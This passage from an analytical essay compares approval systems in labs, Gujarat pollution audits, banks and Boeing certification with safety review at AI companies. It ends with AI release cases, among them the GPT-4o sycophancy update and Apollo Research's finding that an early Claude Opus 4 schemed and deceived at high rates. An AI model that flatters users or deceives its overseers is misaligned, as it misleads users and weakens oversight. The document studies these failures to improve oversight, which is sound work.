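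### Overseers who keep control

Aghion and Tirole's theory implies that an overseer should sometimes give up a decision to get more work out of a subordinate. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, gave participants that choice in a laboratory game. Those with authority often kept it even when they would have earned more by delegating. They also put more effort into the task than was in their financial interest, while many subordinates put in less than was in theirs.

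In a lecture on an earlier version of the research, Fehr (2010) reported that people who were more loss-averse, meaning that a loss troubled them more than an equal gain pleased them, were more likely to keep authority. He also reported that a substantial minority of the people without authority made no effort, although effort would have earned them money.

This makes the earlier arithmetic about overruled reviewers look optimistic. If a quarter of reviewers stopped searching altogether, a company that acts on half of their findings would fix the flaw 15% of the time instead of 20%. The quarter is invented, and safety reviewers may care more about their work than laboratory participants care about a game, though even conscientious people can conclude that a search is pointless.

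The experiment's implications for chief executives are less clear, because a chief executive who keeps the final decision may simply want to control a risk they will have to answer for. Still, it seems unwise to let the person who holds authority decide how much of it to delegate, as OpenAI's framework does.

### Advisers who reveal more than theory predicts

Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts that a biased adviser will give only vague reports. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) tested this prediction in the laboratory. Advisers' messages were more informative than the theory predicts, even in its most informative equilibrium, and recipients relied on them more than they should have.

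One explanation is that people think only a step or two ahead. Suppose the truth is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the adviser wants the listener to choose 4. An adviser who expects to be believed says 4, while one who expects the listener to subtract 1 says 5. When people stop after a step or two, their messages still partly reveal the truth. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, had Taiwanese participants play one version of the game with three possible true values and another with five. The messages again revealed more of the truth than the theory predicts, and Hsieh and Wang could sort the participants by how many steps ahead they seemed to think.

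Another explanation is that people dislike lying. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, designed an experiment with team decisions to compare the two explanations. They found that the vast majority of truthful messages in the strategic game were also the sender's best choice given their beliefs.

This is somewhat encouraging for a company whose reviewers only advise. But if advisers are truthful because they expect honest advice to be effective, a chief executive who visibly discounts every warning gives them a reason to exaggerate the next one. Cai and Wang also found that advisers' and listeners' average earnings were very close to the theory's predictions. The additional information did not make listeners noticeably better off, perhaps because some of them trusted advisers who were exaggerating. The theory's comparison of advice and delegation may therefore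 be roughly right even though it mispredicts what people say.

### Reviewers who believe their own bias

A biased reviewer in these models knows the truth and slants the report, but real reviewers may slant their reports without realizing it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for this unconscious bias in three experiments.

The first experiment involved 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether the company's accounts complied. Half of the questionnaires described the auditor as hired by the company, and the other half as working for an outside investor. Auditors in the company role approved 29% of the accounts, compared with 21% for those in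 the investor role. If the role made no difference, a gap that large would appear about 4% of the time. Years of experience did not affect the answers.

The effect was a modest eight percentage points, but its cause was weak too, since the client was imaginary and nobody had to justify an opinion to it. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be strict. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had just signed a consent form whose title included the words "Auditor independence and bias".

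The second experiment tested whether a reward for accuracy removes the bias. Moore and colleagues divided 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. Everyone read the same file about a company for sale. The advisers commented on their clients' valuations and then gave their own estimate, which only the experimenter saw. They were asked to be as impartial as they could, and they earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of eight professors.

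The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Some advisers earned a fixed fee, some shared in the client's result, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. These differences in pay did not significantly change the private estimates. Even the advisers on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from the client's success, gave estimates that favoured their client. But with only 56 advisers across six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

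Financial incentives did affect what the advisers told their clients. Half of those on a fixed fee endorsed the client's valuation without changes, but only 17% of those hoping for future business did. Two-thirds of the changes this second group suggested would have made the client's position more extreme, so their lower endorsement rate was not a sign of independence.

The advisers knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated by how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. A third experiment, with another 112 people, compared advisers who never met their client with others who sat beside the client or chatted with them first. The relationship made no significant difference, and the private estimates were again far apart, at $16.5 million for the sellers' advisers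 and $11.3 million for the buyers'. When Moore and colleagues offered these advisers a bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, 57% accepted it, but only 25% were that close.

For AI approval, the worrying case is a reviewer who cares about accidents exactly as much as the board does but sincerely underestimates the risk. The buyers' advisers gave estimates 30% below the experts'. In the ship-or-hold example, a reviewer with h = 50 who underestimated every risk by 30% would ship models with a true risk of up to about 2.9%. The board would lose 0.018, the same as with a reviewer who estimates risk correctly but counts the harm of an accident as 35. Asking about values could reveal the second reviewer, if they answered honestly, but not the first, who shares the board's values.

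Protecting people who report bad news doesn't help here, because these reviewers don't think they have any to report. Paying for accuracy might help more if the reward were larger than $3, or if reviewers learned over many cases how far off they had been. A simpler precaution is to avoid asking for a neutral judgement from anyone who has just argued one side. An engineer who wrote the case for releasing a model is a poor choice to estimate its remaining risk, however honest they are. Dewatripont and Tirole's system of opposing advocates can still work, as long as the overseer doesn't ask either advocate for a balanced view afterwards.

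The bias need not favour release. A safety team that thinks of itself as working for the public could overestimate risks just as sincerely.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most useful field evidence comes from Gujarat, in western India, where plants likely to pollute heavily must hire an auditor, who measures their emissions on three visits a year and reports to the state regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 plants over two years, leaving it unchanged for the rest.

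| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checks the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random 20% without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

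Most of the plants were textile factories, for which a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees. An auditor who charged the usual price of 24,000 was probably not taking all the measurements, so the problem involved hidden effort as well as hidden knowledge.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at plants in the usual system, without telling the auditors. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, the auditors had reported 7% of the plants as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit for 73% of the plants, but the colleges found only 19% in that band. An invented reading just below the limit was presumably safer than a very low one, because it would attract less attention.

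Across all pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings at these plants were within the limits. The auditors falsely reported another 29% of readings as compliant. The reform reduced this false reporting by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but auditors in the reformed system still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the reformed plants than at the others. So the reform did not work by bringing in more honest auditors. An AI company that finds its reviewers too lenient might likewise get better reports from the same people by changing who chooses and pays them.

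### What the plants did about it

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues had emissions measured at the plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants (a standard deviation is a unit based on how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

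This result is less secure than the one about false reports. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the unreformed group, and limiting the influence of the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings are real, including those plants' long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, which were the most likely to be penalized after an accurate report. The regulator issued a closure warning or ordered the plant's utilities cut off in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

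Accurate reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where the plants expected the regulator to act on them. Similarly, an accurate safety review gives a launch team little reason to fix a model if the chief executive always ships. A team that expects a serious finding to stop the release has a reason to fix the model before the review starts. If it has learned that only extreme findings delay a release, it will fix those problems and leave the rest.

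### A package of four changes

Every reformed plant got all four changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, which is too few plants per group for reliable estimates.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, and occasional checks would do little to offset this. Random assignment would not be enough if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Without checks, auditors could easily pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. This reasoning is convincing, but the randomised comparison doesn't test it.

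When the accuracy bonus started in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The bonus is the most likely explanation, although something else might have changed at the same time. The checks also seem to have improved accuracy on their own. Under the usual system, audit firms with a recently checked client reported more accurately at other plants, apparently because they realised that more checks might follow.

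An AI company that adopted only the surprise checks, and let launch managers keep their influence over reviewers' careers, could not count on an 80% reduction in false reports. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, the Gujarat regulator began changing its rules in response to the findings so that audits would be independent.

### Checking before or after the decision

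The auditors in Gujarat measured and reported but did not approve anything. A field experiment in Pakistan tested approval more directly by shifting authority over government purchases between procurement officers and the monitors who checked them in advance. In VoxDev's *Autonomy*, Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat conclude that elaborate checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places. They suggest giving officials more freedom and auditing their purchases rigorously afterwards.

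Their conclusion is a reason not to assume that another approval always makes a decision safer. The approver is also an agent, with their own reasons to delay and possibly less knowledge than the person waiting. A safety lead who must approve every routine experiment could cause similar problems.

However, a later audit can adequately replace approval only if the damage is small or reversible. A government that overpays for stationery loses some money and can discipline the official. A company that discovers after a release that its model helps people build weapons cannot undo what users have learned, and if it has published the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, it cannot withdraw them either. Letting teams act freely and auditing them later therefore suits small training experiments in a well-sealed environment much better than releases. Whether it suits internal deployment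 depends on what the model can access.

### Applying the results to a few risky releases

The Gujarat researchers could compare over a thousand audit readings with the true values. An AI company has only a few major releases a year, and even a badly reviewed model may cause no visible harm. Suppose each release carries a 2% risk of an accident, and a better review process would reduce this to 0.4%. The chance of twenty releases without an accident is about 67% under the worse process and 92% under the better one, so the board could learn very little from a long clean record about which process it had.

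The small number of releases also weakens surprise checks if the company applies them to whole reviews. With five releases a year and a 20% chance of checking each one, a year has about a one-in-three chance of passing without any check. The company would do better to check individual test runs, since a single model may go through hundreds of them.

These checks are easier for AI than for factories in one respect. An AI company can keep an exact copy of the model and repeat the test on it, whereas the colleges in Gujarat typically arrived ten days after the auditor, when a plant's emissions might have changed. But repeating a weak test will only reproduce its weak result, so the second team must be free to try harder than the first, with better tools and more attempts. The company should then compare what each team got the model to do.

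Copying the accuracy bonus would be riskier. A pollution auditor's main task is to take standard measurements, and a bonus for accuracy encourages that. For safety reviewers, a bonus for matching the second team's results would create Holmström and Milgrom's problem, because it would encourage them to favour the tests that are easiest to repeat.

Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the colleges checking the auditors' work might begin to collude with them. Two teams inside one company, often both holding its shares, would probably face this danger sooner, and with far more money at stake than a 45,000-rupee fee.

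Because real accidents are rare, a company could test its reviewers on cases where it already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which the overseer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the agent reports the change. An AI company could train a hidden flaw into a copy of a model and give the copy to its reviewers without telling them. After ten such trials, a team that finds 80% of planted flaws should have found about eight, and a team that finds 40% about four. The board would learn how hard its reviewers search without waiting for an accident, but only for the kinds of flaw that someone at the company had already imagined.

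## The record of delegated approval in banks and aircraft certification

Banks and aircraft makers have let insiders approve risks for decades, and both leave records that AI companies don't have. A bank learns within a couple of years which of its loans went bad, and investigators can read internal emails after an air crash. But nobody randomly assigned these banks or aircraft to an approval arrangement, so each result could have other causes.

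### A second approval for risky mortgages

At many banks, loan officers earn more by lending more, but a risk manager on a fixed salary can refuse the loans they propose. Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, studied 75,000 mortgage applications at one bank and found that requiring the risk manager's approval cut default rates by more than half.

At the bank described in Berg's 2014 working paper, the loan officer enters the borrower's income and debts and the value of the home, and software produces a rating from 1 (best) to 12. If the rating is good or the loan is small relative to the home's value, the loan officer can grant the loan alone. Otherwise a risk manager, who never speaks to the borrower, reads the file, questions the loan officer by email or telephone, and decides. Until April 2009, only loans larger than the value of the home needed the risk manager's approval. In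 May 2009 the bank extended this requirement, mainly to borrowers with ratings of 6 to 8 who wanted to borrow between 90% and 100% of the home's value.

The odds of default within two years fell by almost 60% for loans that newly needed approval, relative to loans whose rule had not changed. Berg also compared borrowers on either side of the new cutoff. Those with a rating of 5, whom a loan officer could still approve alone, defaulted in 4.36% of cases. Only 2.54% of those with a rating of 6 defaulted, even though their rating indicated a higher risk.

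The main reason to doubt that the effect is causal is that something else may have happened to the same group of borrowers in May 2009. However, default rates in both groups had been flat until then, and the comparison at the cutoff does not depend on the date. Loan officers could also have changed the figures until an application fell on their side of the cutoff. The bank kept every version they entered, and when Berg used only the first, the estimated effect shrank from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

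Fewer defaults don't by themselves show that the rule helped the bank, since a bank could avoid all defaults by not lending. By the working paper's formula, the loans that risk managers rejected near the cutoff would have defaulted at about 10% over two years (the paper prints 15%, which doesn't follow from the formula). The bank expected to recover about 69% of a defaulted loan of this kind, so it would have lost roughly 1.5% a year on the rejected loans, against a margin of about 1%. Rejecting them was therefore profitable, but only slightly. In *Session on "Risk Management"*, a discussion of the paper, DeYoung (2014) asked why the bank had not introduced the rule during the preceding boom and pointed out that the rule's effects on earnings and growth were unknown. The rule may be worth having only in a downturn.

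The risk manager, who could veto a loan, knew less than the loan officer proposing it, which is odd given the theory. Berg's conference slides compare the risk manager to the devil's advocate in the Catholic procedure for naming saints, who "doesn't know more, but different incentives". Candidates for sainthood rarely failed, because the prospect of an opponent was enough to enforce appropriate behaviour. The bank's risk managers likewise accepted about 80% of applications. The effect was the same for experienced and inexperienced loan officers, which suggests that it did not come from risk managers being better at the job.

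An AI company might therefore benefit from giving a veto to someone who is not its best expert. But the evidence on a new model is seldom as easy to read as an income statement, which a risk manager in another city can check.

### Bad news before a handover

The risk managers in Berg's study judged other people's proposals. A reviewer who cleared an AI model last year and now sees signs of trouble has the harder task of reporting on their own earlier judgement.

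Loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina recommended how much to lend to a firm and then rated the firm's prospects every month, so a poor rating reflected badly on their own lending. In *Information and incentives inside the firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) used a rule that the bank tried to follow, which was to move each firm to a new officer after three years. Their 2008 working paper covers 100 officers and 1,248 firms. The monthly chance of a handover was below 5% for the first two and a half years and rose above 15% just before the three-year mark.

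Hertzberg and colleagues compared each rating with those that other banks gave the same firm in the same month, to separate the officer's candour from the firm's health. At the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1. At the end of the third year, with a successor about to arrive, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

The officers seem to have had the bad news all along. A computer rating, which they could not adjust, was equally informative throughout, so they had not stopped gathering the figures it relied on. The change also appeared among officers who ended up keeping their firms, so the threat of a successor was enough to cause it.

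Career incentives explain why loan officers downgraded firms before a handover. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms, but if the successor exposed the problem instead, the damage to the officer's career was two to four times as large. Successors lost nothing by reporting a problem in their first six months. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled, did not change their ratings as a handover approached.

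The estimate's main weakness is that it holds only for relationships that lasted almost three years, which may differ from shorter ones. It also can't show how often a bank should rotate its officers. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) argues that rotation can backfire when the bank cannot verify what its officers know. If a loan fails after a handover, the bank cannot tell whether to blame the old officer or the new one, so both have less reason to work.

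OpenAI's one-year terms for members of its Safety Advisory Group would work like rotation only if new members reopened their predecessors' decisions. If they review only the next model, they won't find out what their predecessors failed to report about the last one. For models already in use inside a company, assigning a second reviewer after some months would come closer to the Argentine bank's rotation.

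### The rank of the chief risk officer

Reviewers with more standing should find it easier to block what they review. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) built an index of how seriously 72 large American bank holding companies took risk management from 1994 onwards. The index covers whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also includes whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience and whether it met more often than average.

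Their measure of danger, tail risk, is the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, and it averaged 4.7% overall. When they compared banks with one another, an index one standard deviation higher went with tail risk 5.4% lower, which would reduce the average fall to about 4.4%. When they compared each bank with itself over time, tail risk was 13.2% lower for the same difference in the index. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008.

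Ellul and Yerramilli's study is the weakest of the bank studies as evidence of cause. A cautious bank may both avoid risk and promote its risk officer, in which case copying the promotion would achieve nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and think caution is not the whole explanation, but they also say its effect is very hard to separate from that of risk management. Some of their results support the caution explanation. Banks that suffered most in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in later years and did not strengthen it more than other banks did, as would be expected if a bank's attitude to risk rarely changed.

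Giving someone the title of chief risk officer evidently offers no protection by itself. Every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, but that person was among the five best paid in only about a fifth of all the yearly observations. A company that appoints a head of safety has taken a step that all these banks had taken by the crisis.

### Risk estimates that set their own consequences

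Bank regulators require a minimum amount of capital, which is shareholder funding that can absorb losses. Under international rules introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models, once supervisors had approved them, to estimate each borrower's probability of default. A higher estimate meant a higher capital requirement. AI companies' capability thresholds work similarly, in that the developer's own assessment determines which safeguards it needs.

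*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines 45 banks in Germany that moved to model-based regulation one loan portfolio at a time. For several years, two banks could lend to the same firm and both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, while only one bank's estimate affected how much capital it had to hold against the loan. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not.

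In every year from 2008 to 2012, actual defaults in the portfolios under the new system exceeded the banks' estimates, while estimates for the other portfolios were about right or slightly too high. Yet the banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, so someone there probably knew these loans were riskier than reported. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the loans under the new system by 76%.

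Supervisors approved the better-performing models first, which should have made the early estimates more accurate, though banks might have started with the portfolios that their models made look safest. The estimates also understated risk most where doing so saved the most capital, including at banks that were short of capital.

Behn and colleagues do not describe this as fraud. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its risk estimate did not suddenly drop. The gap was wider for loans granted after the reform, and the models seem to have gradually become worse at measuring risk once something depended on their estimates. If a "High" rating always led to months of extra work, a safety team's ratings could gradually become less accurate in the same way, even if each choice about tools, attempts or borderline results was defensible on its own.

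Relying on verifiable figures does not solve this problem. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* reports that loan officers widely manipulated the hard data they entered into internal rating models, especially weak performers near the end of the year. The manipulation cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

### How Boeing employees certify for the regulator

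The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a government agency, but some of its reviewers work for the company under review. American aviation regulators have delegated parts of their work to private individuals since the 1920s. The FAA used to appoint individual Boeing engineers to act for it, and they reported to FAA staff. Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, under which the company chooses and manages the employees who act for the FAA. At the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of roughly 40 people supervised about 1,500 such employees at Boeing.

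A manufacturer with a new or modified aircraft first agrees with the FAA on which safety rules apply. It then submits certification plans that list the tests and analyses that will show each system complies. The FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to delegate to the company. At Boeing, one group of engineers produces the evidence for the delegated plans, and another, acting for the FAA, decides whether it meets the rules. The FAA issues the certificate for the design. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the FAA can let the company issue.

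The share of plans that a regulator delegates can change during a project. According to the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 plans for the 737 MAX early in the project, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

### What happened to the 737 MAX software

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In its final form, MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the nose down repeatedly.

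MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor readings on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Indonesian investigators also found faults in the maintenance of the Lion Air aircraft and in the crew's handling of the emergency.

Boeing had commercial reasons to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots of the older 737 needed simulator training for the MAX. The table draws on the 2020 final report by the Democratic majority of the House transportation committee and on the inspector general's work.

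| | What Boeing staff knew | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator test, 2012 | A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic | Nothing, though four of the employees acting for the FAA knew of the test |
| Description of MCAS, 2013 | Staff feared that calling it a new function would mean more certification work and training | An account of MCAS as a change to an existing system |
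| Redesign, 2016 | MCAS would now work at low speeds and move the tail up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6 | FAA flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers and the staff who set training requirements did not |
| Pilots' manual, 2016 | The chief technical pilot asked to leave MCAS out, and learned some months later how far the redesign went | The request, which the FAA group in charge of training granted on the basis of the earlier design |

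Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a false activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, within about four seconds. If Boeing had rated such an event as catastrophic, the rules would have barred a design in which a single failure could cause it. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

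A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had received some information about MCAS, but in fragments that went to separate groups, which made it hard for anyone to see the full picture. The panel thought that FAA specialists with all the information would probably have demanded a closer review. For a large AI company, this failure is in some ways more worrying than a reviewer hiding a result from the chief executive, because each group might have answered honestly if asked about its own part.

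In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him. Some of the failures were the FAA's. The House report describes FAA managers who sided with Boeing against their own specialists, for example over how well the MAX protected its rudder cables from engine debris.

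### Pressure on the delegated reviewers

In 2016, while certification was under way, Boeing surveyed its employees who acted for the FAA. According to the House report, 39% of those who answered had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show that pressure changed any particular finding on MCAS. Still, these respondents perceived pressure even though they had a legal duty to an outside regulator, which AI reviewers do not have.

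Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new employee whom a company picks to act on the agency's behalf, and those employees may talk to the FAA directly. Managers who interfere with them face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical new features until it has examined the assumptions behind them.

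The law also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. It credited Boeing with a reorganisation that made interference less likely, but found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the rankings that decide who loses their job in a downturn. Congress gave the FAA a say in who the reviewers are but left Boeing to pay them, unlike the Gujarat trial, which changed both who chose the auditors and who paid them.

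The FAA has taken back some of the authority it delegated to Boeing and returned part of it. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight, and the FAA capped production. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall authorization for three years. Since the end of September 2025 the FAA has again let Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the agency's own inspectors, so it can compare what each finds. It can tighten these terms again if the results are unsatisfactory.

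### The case for delegation

The acting head of the FAA told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the delegated work itself. Even with that money, it might lack the expertise, because the people who best understand a new flight-control system are usually those building it. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation on similar grounds in January 2020 and recommended improving it.

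Supporters also point out that no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Delegation expanded over the same period, so it did not prevent very safe flying. Its contribution is harder to judge because pilot training, air traffic control and the investigation of earlier accidents also improved safety. The record also leaves out both MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign.

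The Boeing 737 MAX case shows a weakness in using a system's apparent novelty to decide what to delegate when the company supplies the description of that system. It does not show that FAA engineers would have caught the flaw if they had kept all the work.

### What AI companies lack

Berg could count defaults on thousands of loans after two years, and Behn and colleagues could compare each bank's estimates with what borrowers then did. AI companies have too few major releases and visible accidents to check their reviewers this way.

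Aviation also has settled standards. Any failure that would destroy a large airliner must be extremely unlikely, and engineers work to a target of about one in a billion flight hours. Boeing's reviewers could still misjudge which failures belonged in that class, but investigators could later check their judgement against the rule. Investigators have much less to check when an AI company's leadership decides that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

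Boeing's reviewers use authority delegated by the FAA, which has twice taken part of it back. An AI company's reviewers use the company's own authority, so the state has no delegation to withdraw if a safety team proves unreliable. The chief executive or the board would have to replace the team.

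## Release and training decisions at AI companies, case by case

To find out how an AI company approved a model, outsiders mostly depend on the company's own account, journalists' unnamed sources and, since 2026, testimony in lawsuits. The cases below rely little on leaked documents, which would be the best evidence of what reviewers wrote at the time.

Five questions apply to each case: who knew what, what they recommended, who decided, what followed, and how outsiders know. The source of the information affects how far to trust the other answers. A company is believable when it admits a mistake, but it chooses how much background to include. A legal complaint contains one side's claims, which remain allegations until a court has tested them.

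### The Bing test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that gave some users answers from an early form of GPT-4, months before OpenAI released the model. The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review such uses beforehand but had not reviewed this one. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described the episode under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to get used to following its procedures before it had a model that posed such a risk.

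Microsoft told the New York Times in 2024 that the tests in India had used no OpenAI model, then confirmed that a small test had used one without the board's prior review. A company has little reason to invent such an admission, so it is well established that the test bypassed the board.

It is less clear who at OpenAI knew. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in 2025 that the company's independent directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway. They had just left a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey's account is a reconstruction, but it fits the video testimony of one of those directors, Tasha McCauley, who said the board "did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed", according to Courthouse News.

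### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

The following year, people at OpenAI disagreed about whether the same board had to review a new model, which the New Yorker identified as GPT-4 Turbo. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer at the time, testified that Altman told her the legal department considered a review unnecessary, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. When asked, she said he had not been telling the truth. Hagey had already reported that Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied having said a review was unnecessary.

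Murati took part in the conversation and described it under oath, which makes her account better evidence than an anonymous one. But she and Altman had fallen out by the time he was dismissed in November 2023. Altman might also have misunderstood the lawyers rather than misrepresented them.

Either way, the disagreement was about whether the reviewers would see the model at all. As Murati described it, Altman's claim was easy to check because she only had to ask the lawyer. A company could prevent this kind of dispute by having its lawyers send any exemption directly to the reviewers in writing.

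### One week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later the Washington Post reported that staff had fitted the tests for severe risks into one week to meet the launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. One of the anonymous sources, from OpenAI's Preparedness team, said that a week had been enough but that the schedule was "squeezed" and not the best way to do the tests. A company spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

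The two sides therefore more or less agree about the week but disagree about whether it was enough. Calling the tests "complete" does not settle that, because a team can complete a fixed list of tests in a week without having had time to follow up a strange result, like the two evaluators in the invented case. That September, the Wall Street Journal reported, again from unnamed sources, that a fuller analysis after the launch had put the model above OpenAI's own limit for persuasion. OpenAI's published persuasion rating was "medium", the highest its rules then allowed for a release.

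None of these reports establishes who set the date. In a complaint published by Tech Justice Law Project (2025), a ChatGPT user alleges that Altman "personally directed" a strategy of putting a rushed release ahead of vulnerable users' safety. If a court accepted that allegation, it would establish who set the date.

### The testers who thought something was off

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. The account below comes from OpenAI's own explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in early May.

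Before the launch, the new version did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery to check this. It went ahead because users had reacted well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The testers had soft information in Aghion and Tirole's sense, and OpenAI gave more weight to hard information that measured something else. People tend to like being agreed with, at least for the length of a trial, so the flaw may even have contributed to the favourable user data. OpenAI did not disclose whether any tester recommended holding the update, or who overrode the doubts. There may have been no confrontation, since a tester who remarks that a model feels off may not expect anyone to stop a launch over it.

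OpenAI then changed the rule. It committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user data looked good. On paper, this gives testers' impressions much more weight. Its effect depends on how strong an impression has to be to block a launch, because some tester will probably feel uneasy about every model.

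### Precautions and late tests at Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, which protect the model from theft and limit the help it gives with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company said it could no longer rule out, as clearly as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the threshold requiring these safeguards, but it had not determined that the model had done so. Under the policy then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made such decisions.

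In this documented case, Anthropic responded to uncertainty with caution, using safeguards that cost money and block some harmless questions. But it still put Opus 4 on sale the same day. The decision shows that Anthropic's process could add protections to a launch, which is easier than stopping one.

The documents published with Opus 4 also include an explicit recommendation against deployment. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, examined an early version, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it internally or externally. Anthropic said it had largely corrected the problem in the later version it released. Because the recommendation was published, readers could judge whether the company had responded adequately, which few other releases allow.

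Anthropic has also admitted smaller failures. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It also reported that standard techniques might have slightly improved the model's performance in some other evaluations. The company judged the risk minimal in every case. The weak testing is the more interesting admission because a chief executive would have found it harder to spot than a missed date.

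### Releases that go by another name

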